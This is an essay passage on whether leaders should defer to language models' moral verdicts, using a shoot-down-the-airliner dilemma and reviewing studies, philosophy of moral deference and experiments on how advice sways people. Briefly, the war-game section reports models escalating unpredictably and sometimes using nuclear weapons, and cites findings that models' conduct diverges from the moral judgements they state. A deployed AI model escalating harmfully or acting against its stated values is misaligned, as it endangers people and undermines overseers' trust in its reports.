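A language model usually reaches a moral verdict from patterns it learned in training, rather than by checking the proposal against a list of rules. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The text includes philosophy, court judgments, sermons and arguments on internet forums, so the model learns how people argue about killing one person to save others. People or other models then compare its answers or score them against written principles, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

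When a leader asks about the airliner, the model's input is her question, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions from the company that runs it. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Many recent models produce long reasoning before they answer. Because picking tokens usually involves chance, the same question can get different answers.

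In this process, a model's answers may imply a value for k even though nobody has to write one down, and that value can vary from model to model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compared two OpenAI models by asking each 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5 per cent of the time and no 30.7 per cent, and most of its other answers discussed the difficulty without choosing. The reasoning model o1-mini answered yes 99.2 per cent of the time. When asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, GPT-4o never answered yes, while o1-mini did so 40.1 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, but the gap between them shows how much a verdict can depend on which model a government has bought.

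A language model can easily write "shoot, and you will have wronged the passengers" and explain Walzer's reasons. That makes it more expressive than the governor, but the sentence is weak evidence that the model weighed the wrong when it produced the verdict, because its training text contains many similar statements. A user who asks for only a yes or a no also won't be told that shooting wrongs the passengers.

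### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered two arguments against autonomous weapons that were meant to hold however good the technology became. One, as John Danaher sets it out in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), is that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce that judgement to a complete list of principles, and nobody can. In support, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser cite John McDowell, who thought that any moral code, however subtle, would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. They also cite Jonathan Dancy, who thinks that moral judgement works case by case and doesn't rest on general principles.

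This objection is strong against Arkin's governor, which is a code. Its list includes cemeteries but won't include something that nobody foresaw. Arkin partly guards against this by having the robot hold fire unless a rule requires it to shoot, so an unforeseen case will usually end with the robot doing nothing. In a dirty-hands decision, though, doing nothing may lead to disaster.

This argument is weaker against machines that learn. Danaher points out that a machine could infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, without a programmer stating them. Don Howard, in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, wants to supplement Arkin's rules by training machines to develop moral habits much as children do. Arkin objects that learning produces a black box, a machine that can't reconstruct a justification for its choice and whose operator can't reliably predict what it will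 do. Howard replies that humans are unpredictable too, and that their justifications are rationalisations after the fact.

Howard's reply works better for soldiers than for advisers. A leader who asks for advice needs to know the basis for the verdict so that she can check it, and a rationalisation might not reveal it. Language models have sharpened the choice between the two designs. They answer questions that no programmer foresaw, which is strong evidence against the idea that a machine needs a complete code before it can produce moral answers at all. But nobody can inspect the rules behind those answers the way an operator can inspect Arkin's constraints.

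Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's other argument is that a machine couldn't act for the right reasons, even if its decisions in war were as good as a human's. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules of war but is unmoved by the moral reasons for them. Most of us would be uneasy about an army of such soldiers. They also cite Bernard Williams's complaint that utilitarianism can give the right answer in a hard case and still be wrong to treat it as obvious, which is close to Walzer's complaint about leaders who don't struggle.

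Danaher replies by imagining a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. It's hard to prefer the soldier. In *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), Young adds that real troops don't always act for the right reasons, and argues that a machine incapable of acting for the wrong ones is morally preferable. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser themselves allow that a machine might be enough better than human soldiers to outweigh their objection.

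The argument concerns machines that kill. It loses much of its force when extended to a system that only advises, because the head of government does the killing and her reasons are the ones that count. A medical textbook can give the right dose without caring about patients, and an adviser should likewise be judged on whether its verdicts are good.

### Do people rate the advice highly?

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025), Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on ordinary personal dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4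 and by humans without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure.

Readers might rate a model's advice highly only because they like how it is written. A pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* tried to reduce this problem by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. Participants then judged whether GPT-4's or Appiah's advice was more useful on twenty dilemmas from his column.

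Even after controlling for style, these ratings measure what readers find convincing. They are some evidence of quality, because bad moral advice often sounds bad, but they don't show that the advice is correct. The dilemmas in a newspaper column also seldom involve killing 160 people. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old, and newer models may well get better ratings, but that wouldn't establish that their advice is correct either.

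### Who gets the kidney?

Choosing which of two patients receives a kidney is closer to the airliner, since the patient not chosen may die. For *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave such choices to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared their answers with those of people in earlier experiments. In the main test, each model went through the same 14 pairs of patients 60 times. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents.

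The models mostly agreed with people when one patient was plainly the stronger candidate, but often disagreed when the considerations conflicted. People usually put age before drinking habits, for instance, but might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Each of these models treated one consideration as absolute, though nobody had argued that it should be.

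The models were also far more decisive. Minority choices made up 17 per cent of human answers, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent for the eight models with reported figures. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it fairly often and the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on 3,960 human decisions. One of them, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 58 per cent of people's choices to predicting 77 per cent. The models also began to flip the coin, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

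This is a problem for a leader facing a dirty-hands decision, because such decisions nearly always involve conflicting considerations, and the models agreed with people best in cases where nobody needs an adviser. If Nagel was right that some conflicts have no resolution, a system that almost never reports a tie will also mislead her in some of the worst ones. But the public can be wrong too, so disagreeing with its choices doesn't prove that the models were wrong. The study also provides no direct evidence about later models.

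Driving dilemmas show a similar pattern. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found that, compared with humans, most models in the GPT-4o family had about twice as strong a preference for people who obeyed the law, and less than half as strong a preference for the young.

### One decision in two wordings

Researchers can find some faults in a model's moral judgement without knowing the right answer, by asking it about the same decision in two ways. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting. In one of its 218 cases, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. One version asks the model whether it will have the friend do it. The other says the friend is about to do it and asks whether the model will stop him. A model that answers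 no both times is inconsistent, because the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second.

The results for five of the eight models were:

| Model | No both times | Yes both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

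The larger model in each family did better than the smaller one. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias, but it often made the opposite mistake and recommended acting both times. Telling models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias but sometimes increased bias towards action. The cases were also unusually hard, because Lee and colleagues chose ones on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. Omission bias averaged about 30 per cent on these cases, compared with 17 per cent on a random sample. None of the eight was a frontier model when the paper came out.

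The airliner case could be put to an adviser in both versions. In the first, the question is whether the head of government should order the plane shot down. In the second, an automatic defence system is about to fire, and the question is whether the head of government should stop it. A model that answered no to both questions would save the passengers in the first version and kill them in the second, although the plane and the stadium are the same.

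Calling this a bias assumes that the difference between acting and standing by matters little in itself. Nagel thought it did matter, and someone who agreed with him might answer no twice without contradicting himself. So these figures aren't necessarily error rates.

No such defence applies when the two questions are whether you *approve* of an act and whether you *oppose* it. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put questions like these to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. The test covered twenty dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Huang separately measured the models' biases towards the word "yes", towards whichever option came first, and towards affirming whatever the question proposed. The largest possible effect is 1.

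Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, had an effect of −0.91, meaning it tended to answer no whether it was asked about approving or opposing. Most of that effect came from the word "no" itself. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased on the simple yes-or-no test, but when Huang replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B, it showed a pull of 0.42 towards affirming. A model like that would nudge a leader towards yes whether the leader asked if shooting was right or if holding fire was right. Every model showed at least one such effect in every setting tested, although for Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning they were all small.

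The models' underlying judgements were fairly stable. When Huang asked for ratings on a scale instead of a yes or a no, the results changed little with the wording. The models' free-text decisions also matched the ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87. A government seeking a model's verdict should therefore ask for ratings or prose, and ask in several ways. Labs have released stronger models since this test, but Huang's results give little reason to assume that newer models are less prone to hidden effects, because some of the largest were in the newest models tested.

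### What models do in a crisis

War games test models on decisions closer to those a leader makes. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran simulated nuclear crises with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. None ever chose to give way or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

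The games don't show what these models would advise about a real airliner, because no one in a simulated city can be wronged, and a model may escalate because that is what happens in stories about nuclear crises. They do suggest that a model's polite, balanced answers to a newspaper's readers are a poor guide to how it will handle a confrontation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) found more generally that a model's conduct can differ from the moral judgement it gives when asked.

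### The missing answer key

People can trust Kamiar's pocket calculator because anyone who doubts an answer can work out the sum on paper, and manufacturers can test it on millions of sums with known answers. People would soon notice if a calculator gave one wrong answer in a hundred.

Investigators can check part of a verdict on the airliner in this way. If the system estimates a 40 per cent chance that a hijacked plane will hit its target, they can compare many such estimates with what the planes did, although hijackings are rare and shooting a plane down prevents anyone from seeing whether it would have hit. They cannot check the moral part against outcomes. Flight recorders might show where the plane was heading, but not whether saving 3,000 people justified killing 160. Philosophers still disagree about whether any of the bombing of German cities was right, although historians have had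 eighty years to study it.

Every test of moral judgement described here uses a substitute for known correct answers. Arkin's team used the laws of war, Dickerson and colleagues used the choices of ordinary people, and Dillion and colleagues used readers' opinions. Relying on an expert's answers doesn't solve the problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early system that learned medical ethics from a professional ethicist, who scored each case on four duties and said which response was right. The system needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it would predict what its own trainer would say.

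The lack of an answer key for dirty-hands decisions affects how fast machines improve as well as how we test them. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When a program can check an answer, as it can with much mathematics and computer code, developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that succeed. They can't do this for dirty-hands decisions. They can reward answers that raters like, but this may just make the answers more persuasive. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a model's moral verdicts are getting better.

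Consistency is the only thing testers can check without knowing the right answers. If a model approves of shooting down the plane under one wording and opposes it under another, at least one of its answers is wrong, whichever moral theory is true. A government could reasonably refuse to use any system that failed such tests. But Nielsen and an absolutist could both be perfectly consistent and still give the head of government opposite advice.

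## Should a leader believe a moral verdict because a machine gave it?

Suppose somebody did find a way to score moral verdicts, and showed that a system gets them right 90 per cent of the time while heads of government manage 70 per cent. The system's verdict is that shooting down the airliner is right. The head of government can't see why, perhaps because she has only ten minutes to think. If she believes the verdict purely because the system produced it, she is engaging in what philosophers call *moral deference*: holding a moral belief because someone or something else holds it, rather than because one sees the reasons for it. Hardly anyone objects to deference about train times or tumours, but many philosophers think there is something wrong with it in ethics, even when the adviser is reliable. They disagree about what is wrong with it.

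### Trusting the better judge

The best argument for believing the verdict is based on track records. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski developed it for human authorities, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers how it applies to machines. If a judge is reliably better than you, you will be right most often if you adopt its verdicts outright, because giving your own view any weight reintroduces some of your mistakes. Kamiar's comparison with a pocket calculator, in Metro Jacksonville, is a popular version of this argument.

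The arithmetic supports adopting the system's verdict, up to a point. Suppose that in 100 decisions the system is right 90 times and the leader 70 times, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both are then right in 63 cases, only the system in 27, only the leader in 7, and neither in 3. If she always follows the system, she is right 90 times. If she sides with herself in half of their disagreements, she is right 80 times. But her own view is still evidence of how reliable the verdict is. When she and the system agree, they are right in 63 of 66 cases, and when they disagree, the system is right in only 27 of 34. She should adopt its verdict either way, but be less sure of it when she disagrees.

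All this requires the machine to be a better moral judge than the leader. Davia and Palmira argue in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to a peer, someone no better placed than you are. If so, a machine with a proven record should remove the suspicion. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) think in *Artificial moral experts* that some AI systems could qualify as moral experts. They also say people have good reason to distrust their own judgement when they are too personally involved, as most leaders in a crisis probably are.

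Rodríguez-López and Rueda suggest establishing an adviser's record by counting how often it answers moral questions correctly, or by looking at how people who followed its advice have fared. One objection is that someone who can mark the answers doesn't need the adviser. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, replies that you could check an adviser on questions you judge well and then trust it on others, or take other people's word for its reliability, as most of us do with physicists. These replies are good in general but weak for dirty-hands decisions. As the kidney experiments suggested, a good score on easy questions may not carry over to hard ones, and other people's word helps only if some of them have managed to check the adviser.

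### Taking risks with other people's lives

In *A defense of moral deference*, David Enoch (2014) argues that we have a moral duty, other things being equal, to minimise our risk of doing wrong. If deferring to an expert would lower that risk, we may be morally required to defer. We already accept something like this about factual questions. A doctor who guesses at a dose when she could have asked a pharmacist has treated her patient badly, even if the guess is correct. Enoch extends this reasoning to uncertainty about morality itself.

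This argument is powerful in the airliner case, because if the leader insists on working out the answer for herself and gets it wrong, other people, on the plane and in the stadium, bear the consequences. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, thinks Enoch goes too far overall, but agrees that refusing to defer can be reckless when you reasonably believe that someone else is better placed to judge.

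In a dirty-hands case, the duty in Enoch's argument has to concern the risk of choosing the wrong option, all things considered, not the risk of wronging someone. Shooting down the plane wrongs the passengers even if it is the right decision, so no adviser can eliminate that second risk. A leader who only wanted to avoid wronging anyone by her own act would never shoot, and would not need a machine's advice. Enoch's argument also does not help her decide what she owes the passengers afterwards.

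Enoch agrees that moral deference is "fishy". In *Moral Deference*, he traces this to the emotions that usually accompany moral judgements. We want people to care about the particular things that make an act right or wrong, not only about doing whatever turns out to be right. A leader who defers shows that she wants to do the right thing, but not that she cares about the 160 people on the plane. Enoch thinks this explains the unease but doesn't give her a reason to refuse good advice.

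### Knowing without understanding

In *Moral Testimony*, Alison Hills (2013) accepts that other people's word can give us moral knowledge. But she thinks a leader who defers misses something more important, because testimony usually can't give us moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is right. Hills breaks this understanding down into six abilities. A leader who understood why shooting was right could follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She could work out the verdict from the reasons, and supply the reasons if given the verdict. She could also do these last two things in a similar but not identical case, such as a plane heading for a power station.

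Testimony alone doesn't teach these abilities, any more than it teaches someone to swim. They matter partly because they let a leader tell whether the verdict still holds when the situation changes. If the hijackers turned out to sea, a leader who had merely accepted the verdict would have to ask again.

They also matter for what Hills calls morally worthy action, which means doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give the correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he hasn't responded to the reasons themselves. On this view, a head of government who shot down the plane on the system's verdict might do the right thing, but her action would lack moral worth.

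Julia Markovits disagrees. A patient who takes a medicine because a doctor said to seems to have done the right thing for a good reason. Hills replies that the doctor has expertise that the patient lacks, and that in the moral case the virtuous adviser's own action has moral worth while the action of the person who defers does not. This reply is uncomfortable if the adviser is a machine, because unless the machine grasps the reasons for shooting, perhaps nobody involved does.

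Even so, it's hard to believe that the people in the stadium should die so that the leader's decision can have moral worth. The blog Philosophy, et cetera's *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) argues against Hills that the value of understanding doesn't show that we would do better to disregard reliable testimony. Ignoring the verdict doesn't improve a leader's understanding of the situation. Hills herself compares the problem to drinking. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but some people who tried to copy her would fail, so they need a different plan. Likewise, some people should find someone who can tell them what to do. She concludes that trusting moral testimony is typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable.

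A machine could also avoid the problem by showing the leader the reasons. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai compare telling a friend that it is raining with pointing at the window, which lets the friend see the rain without having to trust you. If a system pointed out that the passengers might be about to retake the cockpit, the leader could see for herself why that mattered, even if the system was unreliable in general. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai prefer such machines because they worry that people who just take moral advice will lose the skill of judging. But the leader can learn only what she has the time and ability to see, and ten minutes may not be enough.

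### Google Morals

Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions as Google Maps gives directions. He thinks there would be something wrong with relying on it even if we knew it was reliable. But he distinguishes several kinds of reliance, and they fit the airliner well:

- *Empirical deference* is about facts that bear on a moral question. The leader accepts the system's estimate of p, the chance that the plane will hit the stadium.
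- *Derivative deference* leaves her values alone. She decides how much more weight killing carries than failing to save, which is k, and the system works out what follows.
- *Foundational deference* replaces or adds to her values. She lets the system tell her what k is.

Howell finds little wrong with empirical deference, is somewhat troubled by derivative deference, and thinks foundational deference is the worst. A bare verdict of "right" mixes all three. If the leader can't tell whether the system's verdict differed from hers because it had more information about the plane or because it gave less weight to the passengers, she can't tell what she has deferred to.

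Howell doesn't think the problem with deferring to a machine is a lack of understanding. He describes Sam, who has written one excellent dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it. Sam can explain either side's verdict on any case. When the verdicts conflict, he asks Google Morals which theory is true and does what it recommends. If the app is right, Sam understands why his action is right as well as anyone could, yet something still seems wrong with him.

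Howell thinks the problem is that Sam's belief is unconnected to the rest of his character. A generous person believes that she should give, wants to give, and feels good about it, and these attitudes support one another. Someone who learns from an app that giving is right may have only the belief. A psychopath could learn from Google Morals that suffering is bad without caring about it. This criticism is serious for a dirty-hands decision, because half of the correct verdict may be that the passengers have been wronged, and a leader could sincerely accept that from a machine and feel nothing.

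But Howell is criticising the person, not the decision. He says you should almost always defer if you can't learn a moral fact any other way without substantial drawbacks. He is also criticising only belief based on someone's word. He doesn't object to letting his wife choose his shirt, which he can do without forming any opinion about it. He thinks merely acting on someone's word is more troubling in moral matters than in matters of taste, but it still differs from believing them. The head of government could likewise act on a verdict without believing it, if she thought the system more reliable than she was.

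Hills doubts that deference damages character in this way. Someone might start caring about the needy after learning from a friend that she ought to help them, and a moral intuition that comes out of nowhere can be just as isolated as a belief that comes from an app. Hills reports that Paulina Sliwa suspects the standard examples mislead us, because they often involve people who don't know that killing the innocent is wrong, and their ignorance disturbs us rather than their asking for help. That seems right about the airliner. A leader who had to ask whether the passengers' lives mattered would be frightening, but most philosophers would share a leader's uncertainty about whether 3,000 lives outweigh 160.

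Knutzen's compromise is more convincing than either extreme. He thinks there is a standing presumption in favour of thinking for ourselves about morality. Other reasons can outweigh it, especially when a decision is urgent, but some unease remains, just as a justified harm may still call for an apology. He also thinks it is generally worse to sustain a moral belief by deference than to form one that way. On this view, the head of government may accept the system's verdict during the ten minutes she has, but something has gone wrong if, years later, she still has no other reason to believe that she was right to kill 160 people.

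### Changing her mind without making it up for her

In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore the more restrictive position that moral testimony might give us grounds to revise a judgement even if it can never give us grounds to form one. They don't endorse this position outright.

If ten people split a restaurant bill, and one works out her share as £17.88 while the other nine all get £17.99, she should become less confident in her answer, even though nobody has shown her their working. Their answers suggest that she made a mistake with the figures she already had. Philosophers call this *higher-order evidence*, because it is about how well she has handled her other evidence. A machine's moral verdict could give a leader the same kind of evidence.

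The usual objections to moral deference don't rule out a leader becoming less sure of her own judgement because of a machine's verdict. Those objections are that a moral judgement needs the right feelings or an understanding of the reasons, but a leader who only becomes less sure hasn't formed a new judgement. Roger Crisp objects that accepting moral testimony hands control of our moral sensibility to someone else. Lee, Robson and Sinclair answer that checking whether our own judgement is working properly could be a good example of autonomy. Nguyen (2010), in *Autonomy, Understanding, and Moral Disagreement*, similarly argues that we shouldn't treat ourselves as morally self-sufficient, because moral judgement is as fallible as any other kind.

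In the airliner case, this means that the system can undermine a judgement in favour of killing but can't supply one. If the leader has concluded that she should shoot and the system's verdict is "wrong", she may lose confidence and hold fire. If she has concluded that she shouldn't shoot and the verdict is "right", she may become unsure, but she may not conclude on the system's word that shooting is right.

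This rule seems hard to justify. If the verdict is good enough evidence to move her from confident to undecided, it isn't obvious why the same kind of evidence could never move her a little further, to believing the verdict. Also, if she is still undecided when the plane reaches the stadium, she has in effect chosen not to shoot.

Lee, Robson and Sinclair also wonder whether we should discount moral testimony from people who don't live by it. Their example is Bertie, an honest and reliable judge of right and wrong who says that eating meat is wrong but eats nothing but steak. Many people feel that his word should count for less than a saint's. The UK AI Security Institute found that some AI systems also fail to act on the moral judgements they give. But the example assumes that Bertie is reliable, and if the leader only wants to know whether shooting is right, it's hard to see why Bertie's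 hypocrisy should matter. A real machine's bad conduct matters more, because it may be a sign that the machine isn't reliable.

### Replacing her reasons or adding to them

Lange contrasts two ways of deferring to a machine. Under what he calls *AI preemptionism*, the system's output replaces the user's reasons for and against a claim. Under his own *total evidence* view, the output is one reason among the others, though often a very weighty one.

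He has three main worries about replacement. People who know a system has a good record may assume it has already considered everything they know. Many systems show no hesitation or self-doubt, so users find it hard to notice when something has gone wrong. A user who drops her own reasons for an unexplained output ends up with no reasons. These worries fit chatbots less well, since chatbots give reasons and sometimes express doubt, but the reasons they give may not be what produced the answer.

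Lange proposes that users defer by default to a system that has earned it, and withhold or reconsider their deference under any of four conditions:

- *Domain mismatch:* the question falls outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- *Undermined reliability:* there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- *Conflicting authority:* a comparably reliable person or machine disagrees.
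- *Novel evidence:* the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange writes about expertise in general, with examples from medicine, finance and engineering, so applying these conditions to a moral verdict extends his argument.

Domain mismatch is the clearest problem in the airliner case, because testers can check a system's estimates of p but not its moral verdicts. The leader could reasonably defer to the system's estimate of p without deferring to its verdict. The reliability condition would also rule out a model whose answer changed with the wording of the question.

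The condition about conflicting authority is harder to apply. The ruling of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court conflicts with a verdict of "right". The judges are authorities on law and not necessarily on morality, but their argument about dignity was at least partly moral, and they had far longer than ten minutes to decide. Philosophers disagree too. Lange requires the dissenter to be *comparably reliable*. If any respectable dissenter were enough to rule out deference, no leader could ever defer on a dirty-hands decision. But nobody knows who is comparably reliable on moral questions of this kind.

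An incident from the Falklands War shows why novel evidence matters. According to Defence in Depth's *AI in defence of uncertainty* (2019), an aircraft with an apparently hostile profile approached the British fleet on an intercept course in 1982. The rules of engagement and the law allowed Admiral Woodward to shoot it down, but he chose not to. It turned out to be a Brazilian airliner flying from Durban to Rio de Janeiro. A system that checked only the profile and the rules would have approved shooting it down.

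A leader can use a system's output as evidence only if she can check it against the world. In *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, Hew discusses the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew mistakenly shot down a civilian airliner. He compares the commander to the man in John Searle's "Chinese Room", who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding the language. Hew argues that a command system can undermine a commander's moral agency if it prevents him from finding out whether its information is true. A head of government who sees only the word "right" on a screen is in much the same position.

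Lange thinks that few current systems meet his standard, and a system for judging dirty-hands decisions would surely be among the last to do so. But a leader can use his conditions only to decide when to stop deferring, not how much weight to give the verdict after that.

### What a "right" verdict is worth

Suppose that before she consults the system, the head of government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that shooting is justified. The system approves 90 per cent of justified killings and rejects 90 per cent of unjustified ones.

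In 100 hypothetical cases like this one, the killing is justified in 20, and the system gives the verdict "right" in 18 of those. In the other 80 the killing isn't justified, but the system still gives the verdict "right" in 8. Of the 26 "right" verdicts, 18 are correct, so she should now be about 69 per cent confident that shooting is justified. The other 74 verdicts are "wrong", and 2 of those are mistaken, so a "wrong" verdict should lower her confidence to about 3 per cent.

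| Reliability of the system | Her confidence after "right" | Her confidence after "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 1% |
| 90% | 69% | 3% |
| 80% | 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 37% | 10% |

The two verdicts leave her with such different levels of confidence because she started out doubtful, and only "wrong" agrees with her doubts. At 90 per cent reliability, each verdict changes the odds by a factor of nine, so her starting odds of 1 to 4 rise to 9 to 4 after "right" or fall to 1 to 36 after "wrong". A leader who started at 80 per cent would see the reverse pattern, rising to 97 per cent after "right" and falling to 31 per cent after "wrong".

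The track-record argument can easily lead a leader to put too much confidence in an approval. If only a fifth of such killings are justified, a system that is right 90 per cent of the time will still be wrong in nearly a third of its approvals. A leader who replaced her own view with the verdict and felt 90 per cent sure would be overconfident. If the system is only 70 per cent reliable, she should still think that shooting is probably unjustified, even after it approves.

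The calculation assumes that there is a right answer and that she knows how reliable the system is in cases like this, which she probably doesn't. If she thinks it equally likely that the system is 90 per cent reliable and that it is no better than a coin toss, she should treat it as 70 per cent reliable, and a verdict of "right" should raise her 20 per cent only to 37. The system may also make one kind of error more often than the other. If it approved 90 per cent of justified killings but also 30 per cent of unjustified ones, its approval should raise her to 43 per cent. The calculation also assumes that her 20 per cent and the system's verdict don't rest on the same mistake. If both come from one faulty radar report, the verdict should move her less than the table suggests.

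She might ask a second system. If it were also 90 per cent reliable and made its errors independently of the first, a second "right" would raise her confidence from 69 to 95 per cent, and a "wrong" would return it to 20. But if the second system makes exactly the same errors, its agreement adds nothing. If it copies the first system's verdict four times out of five and otherwise judges independently, its agreement raises her confidence only to 73 per cent. Lee, Robson and Sinclair quote the philosopher Thomas Kelly's remark that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Language models learn from much of the same text, so agreement among five of them may be closer to one independent opinion than to five.

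Even if she is 69 per cent sure that shooting is right, it doesn't follow that she should shoot. If wrongly killing the passengers would be three times as bad as wrongly holding fire, she should shoot only if she is more than 75 per cent sure. Some deontologists require more certainty. In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend theories that use a threshold of "moral certainty" to decide when we may act against people who might be innocent. If a similar standard applied to killing people who certainly are innocent, 69 per cent would be far too low.

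A "wrong" verdict won't change the decision of a leader who starts out 20 per cent sure that she should shoot, because she wasn't going to shoot anyway. Only a "right" verdict could change it, and she has less reason to trust that one. The machine is more useful to a leader who starts out 80 per cent sure. If its verdict is "wrong", her confidence should fall to 31 per cent, and she should hold fire unless she thinks wrongly sparing the plane would be more than twice as bad as wrongly destroying it.

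## What do people do when a machine gives them a moral verdict?

People tend to move towards a machine's moral verdict, even when they say they don't trust machines on moral questions. Most of the experiments that found this measured belief, by asking people what they thought was right after reading some advice. Others came closer to measuring whether people act on a machine's verdict, and one tested whether a machine works as an excuse.

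### Advice on the footbridge

In December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answer was sometimes yes and sometimes no. The researchers then showed these answers to American volunteers who had to judge a trolley problem. Some volunteers knew that the advice came from a chatbot, while others read the same advice attributed to a "moral advisor" (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023).

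ChatGPT's advice strongly affected whether people approved of pushing a stranger off the footbridge. Among those advised to push, 63 per cent thought pushing was right, compared with 25 per cent of those advised against it. The effect was smaller but still clear in the version with a lever.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) repeated the footbridge case with 1,269 people. This time they removed the argument from some of ChatGPT's answers, leaving only the recommendation.

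| Experiment | Adviser | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved after advice not to | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, with argument | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| 2023, with argument | Moral adviser | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| Follow-up, with argument | ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| Follow-up, with argument | Moral adviser | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Follow-up, no argument | ChatGPT | 77% | 23% | 54 |
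| Follow-up, no argument | Moral adviser | 78% | 19% | 59 |

Removing the argument from the advice made no statistically clear difference, and neither did naming ChatGPT as the source. The gap was smaller for ChatGPT in all three comparisons, though, so the label may slightly reduce the advice's influence. Everyone in these experiments received advice, so the gaps combine the effects of advice in both directions and don't show how many people changed their minds. Both experiments counted only people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. In 2023 that left 767 of 1,851 people, and the effect on less attentive readers may well be weaker.

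The volunteers didn't realise how much the advice had influenced them. In Krügel and colleagues' 2023 experiment, 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgement without it. But the judgements people said they would have made on their own still depended on which advice they had read. A head of government who says she had already made up her mind about the airliner, and that the machine only confirmed her decision, could be sincere but mistaken.

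Krügel and colleagues suspect that people take advice because a dilemma is unpleasant and advice offers an easy way out. If so, people might be especially inclined to take advice on a decision like the airliner. The evidence is mixed. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants in total. People who were more afraid of getting a decision wrong followed both ChatGPT and experts more readily, whether or not they trusted AI. But advice had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions, which killing 160 people would surely arouse.

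### Distrusting an adviser and following it anyway

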